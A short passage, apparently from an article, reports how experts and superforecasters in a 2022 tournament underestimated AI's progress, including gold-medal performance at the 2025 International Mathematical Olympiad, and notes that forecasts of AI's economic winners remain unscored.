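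The first accuracy results come from an earlier tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered questions in 2022. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, experts 8.6%. These were forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Nobody has yet scored an expert panel's forecasts of which companies, occupations or countries would gain from it, and the forecasts by Karger and colleagues are for 2030 and 2050.
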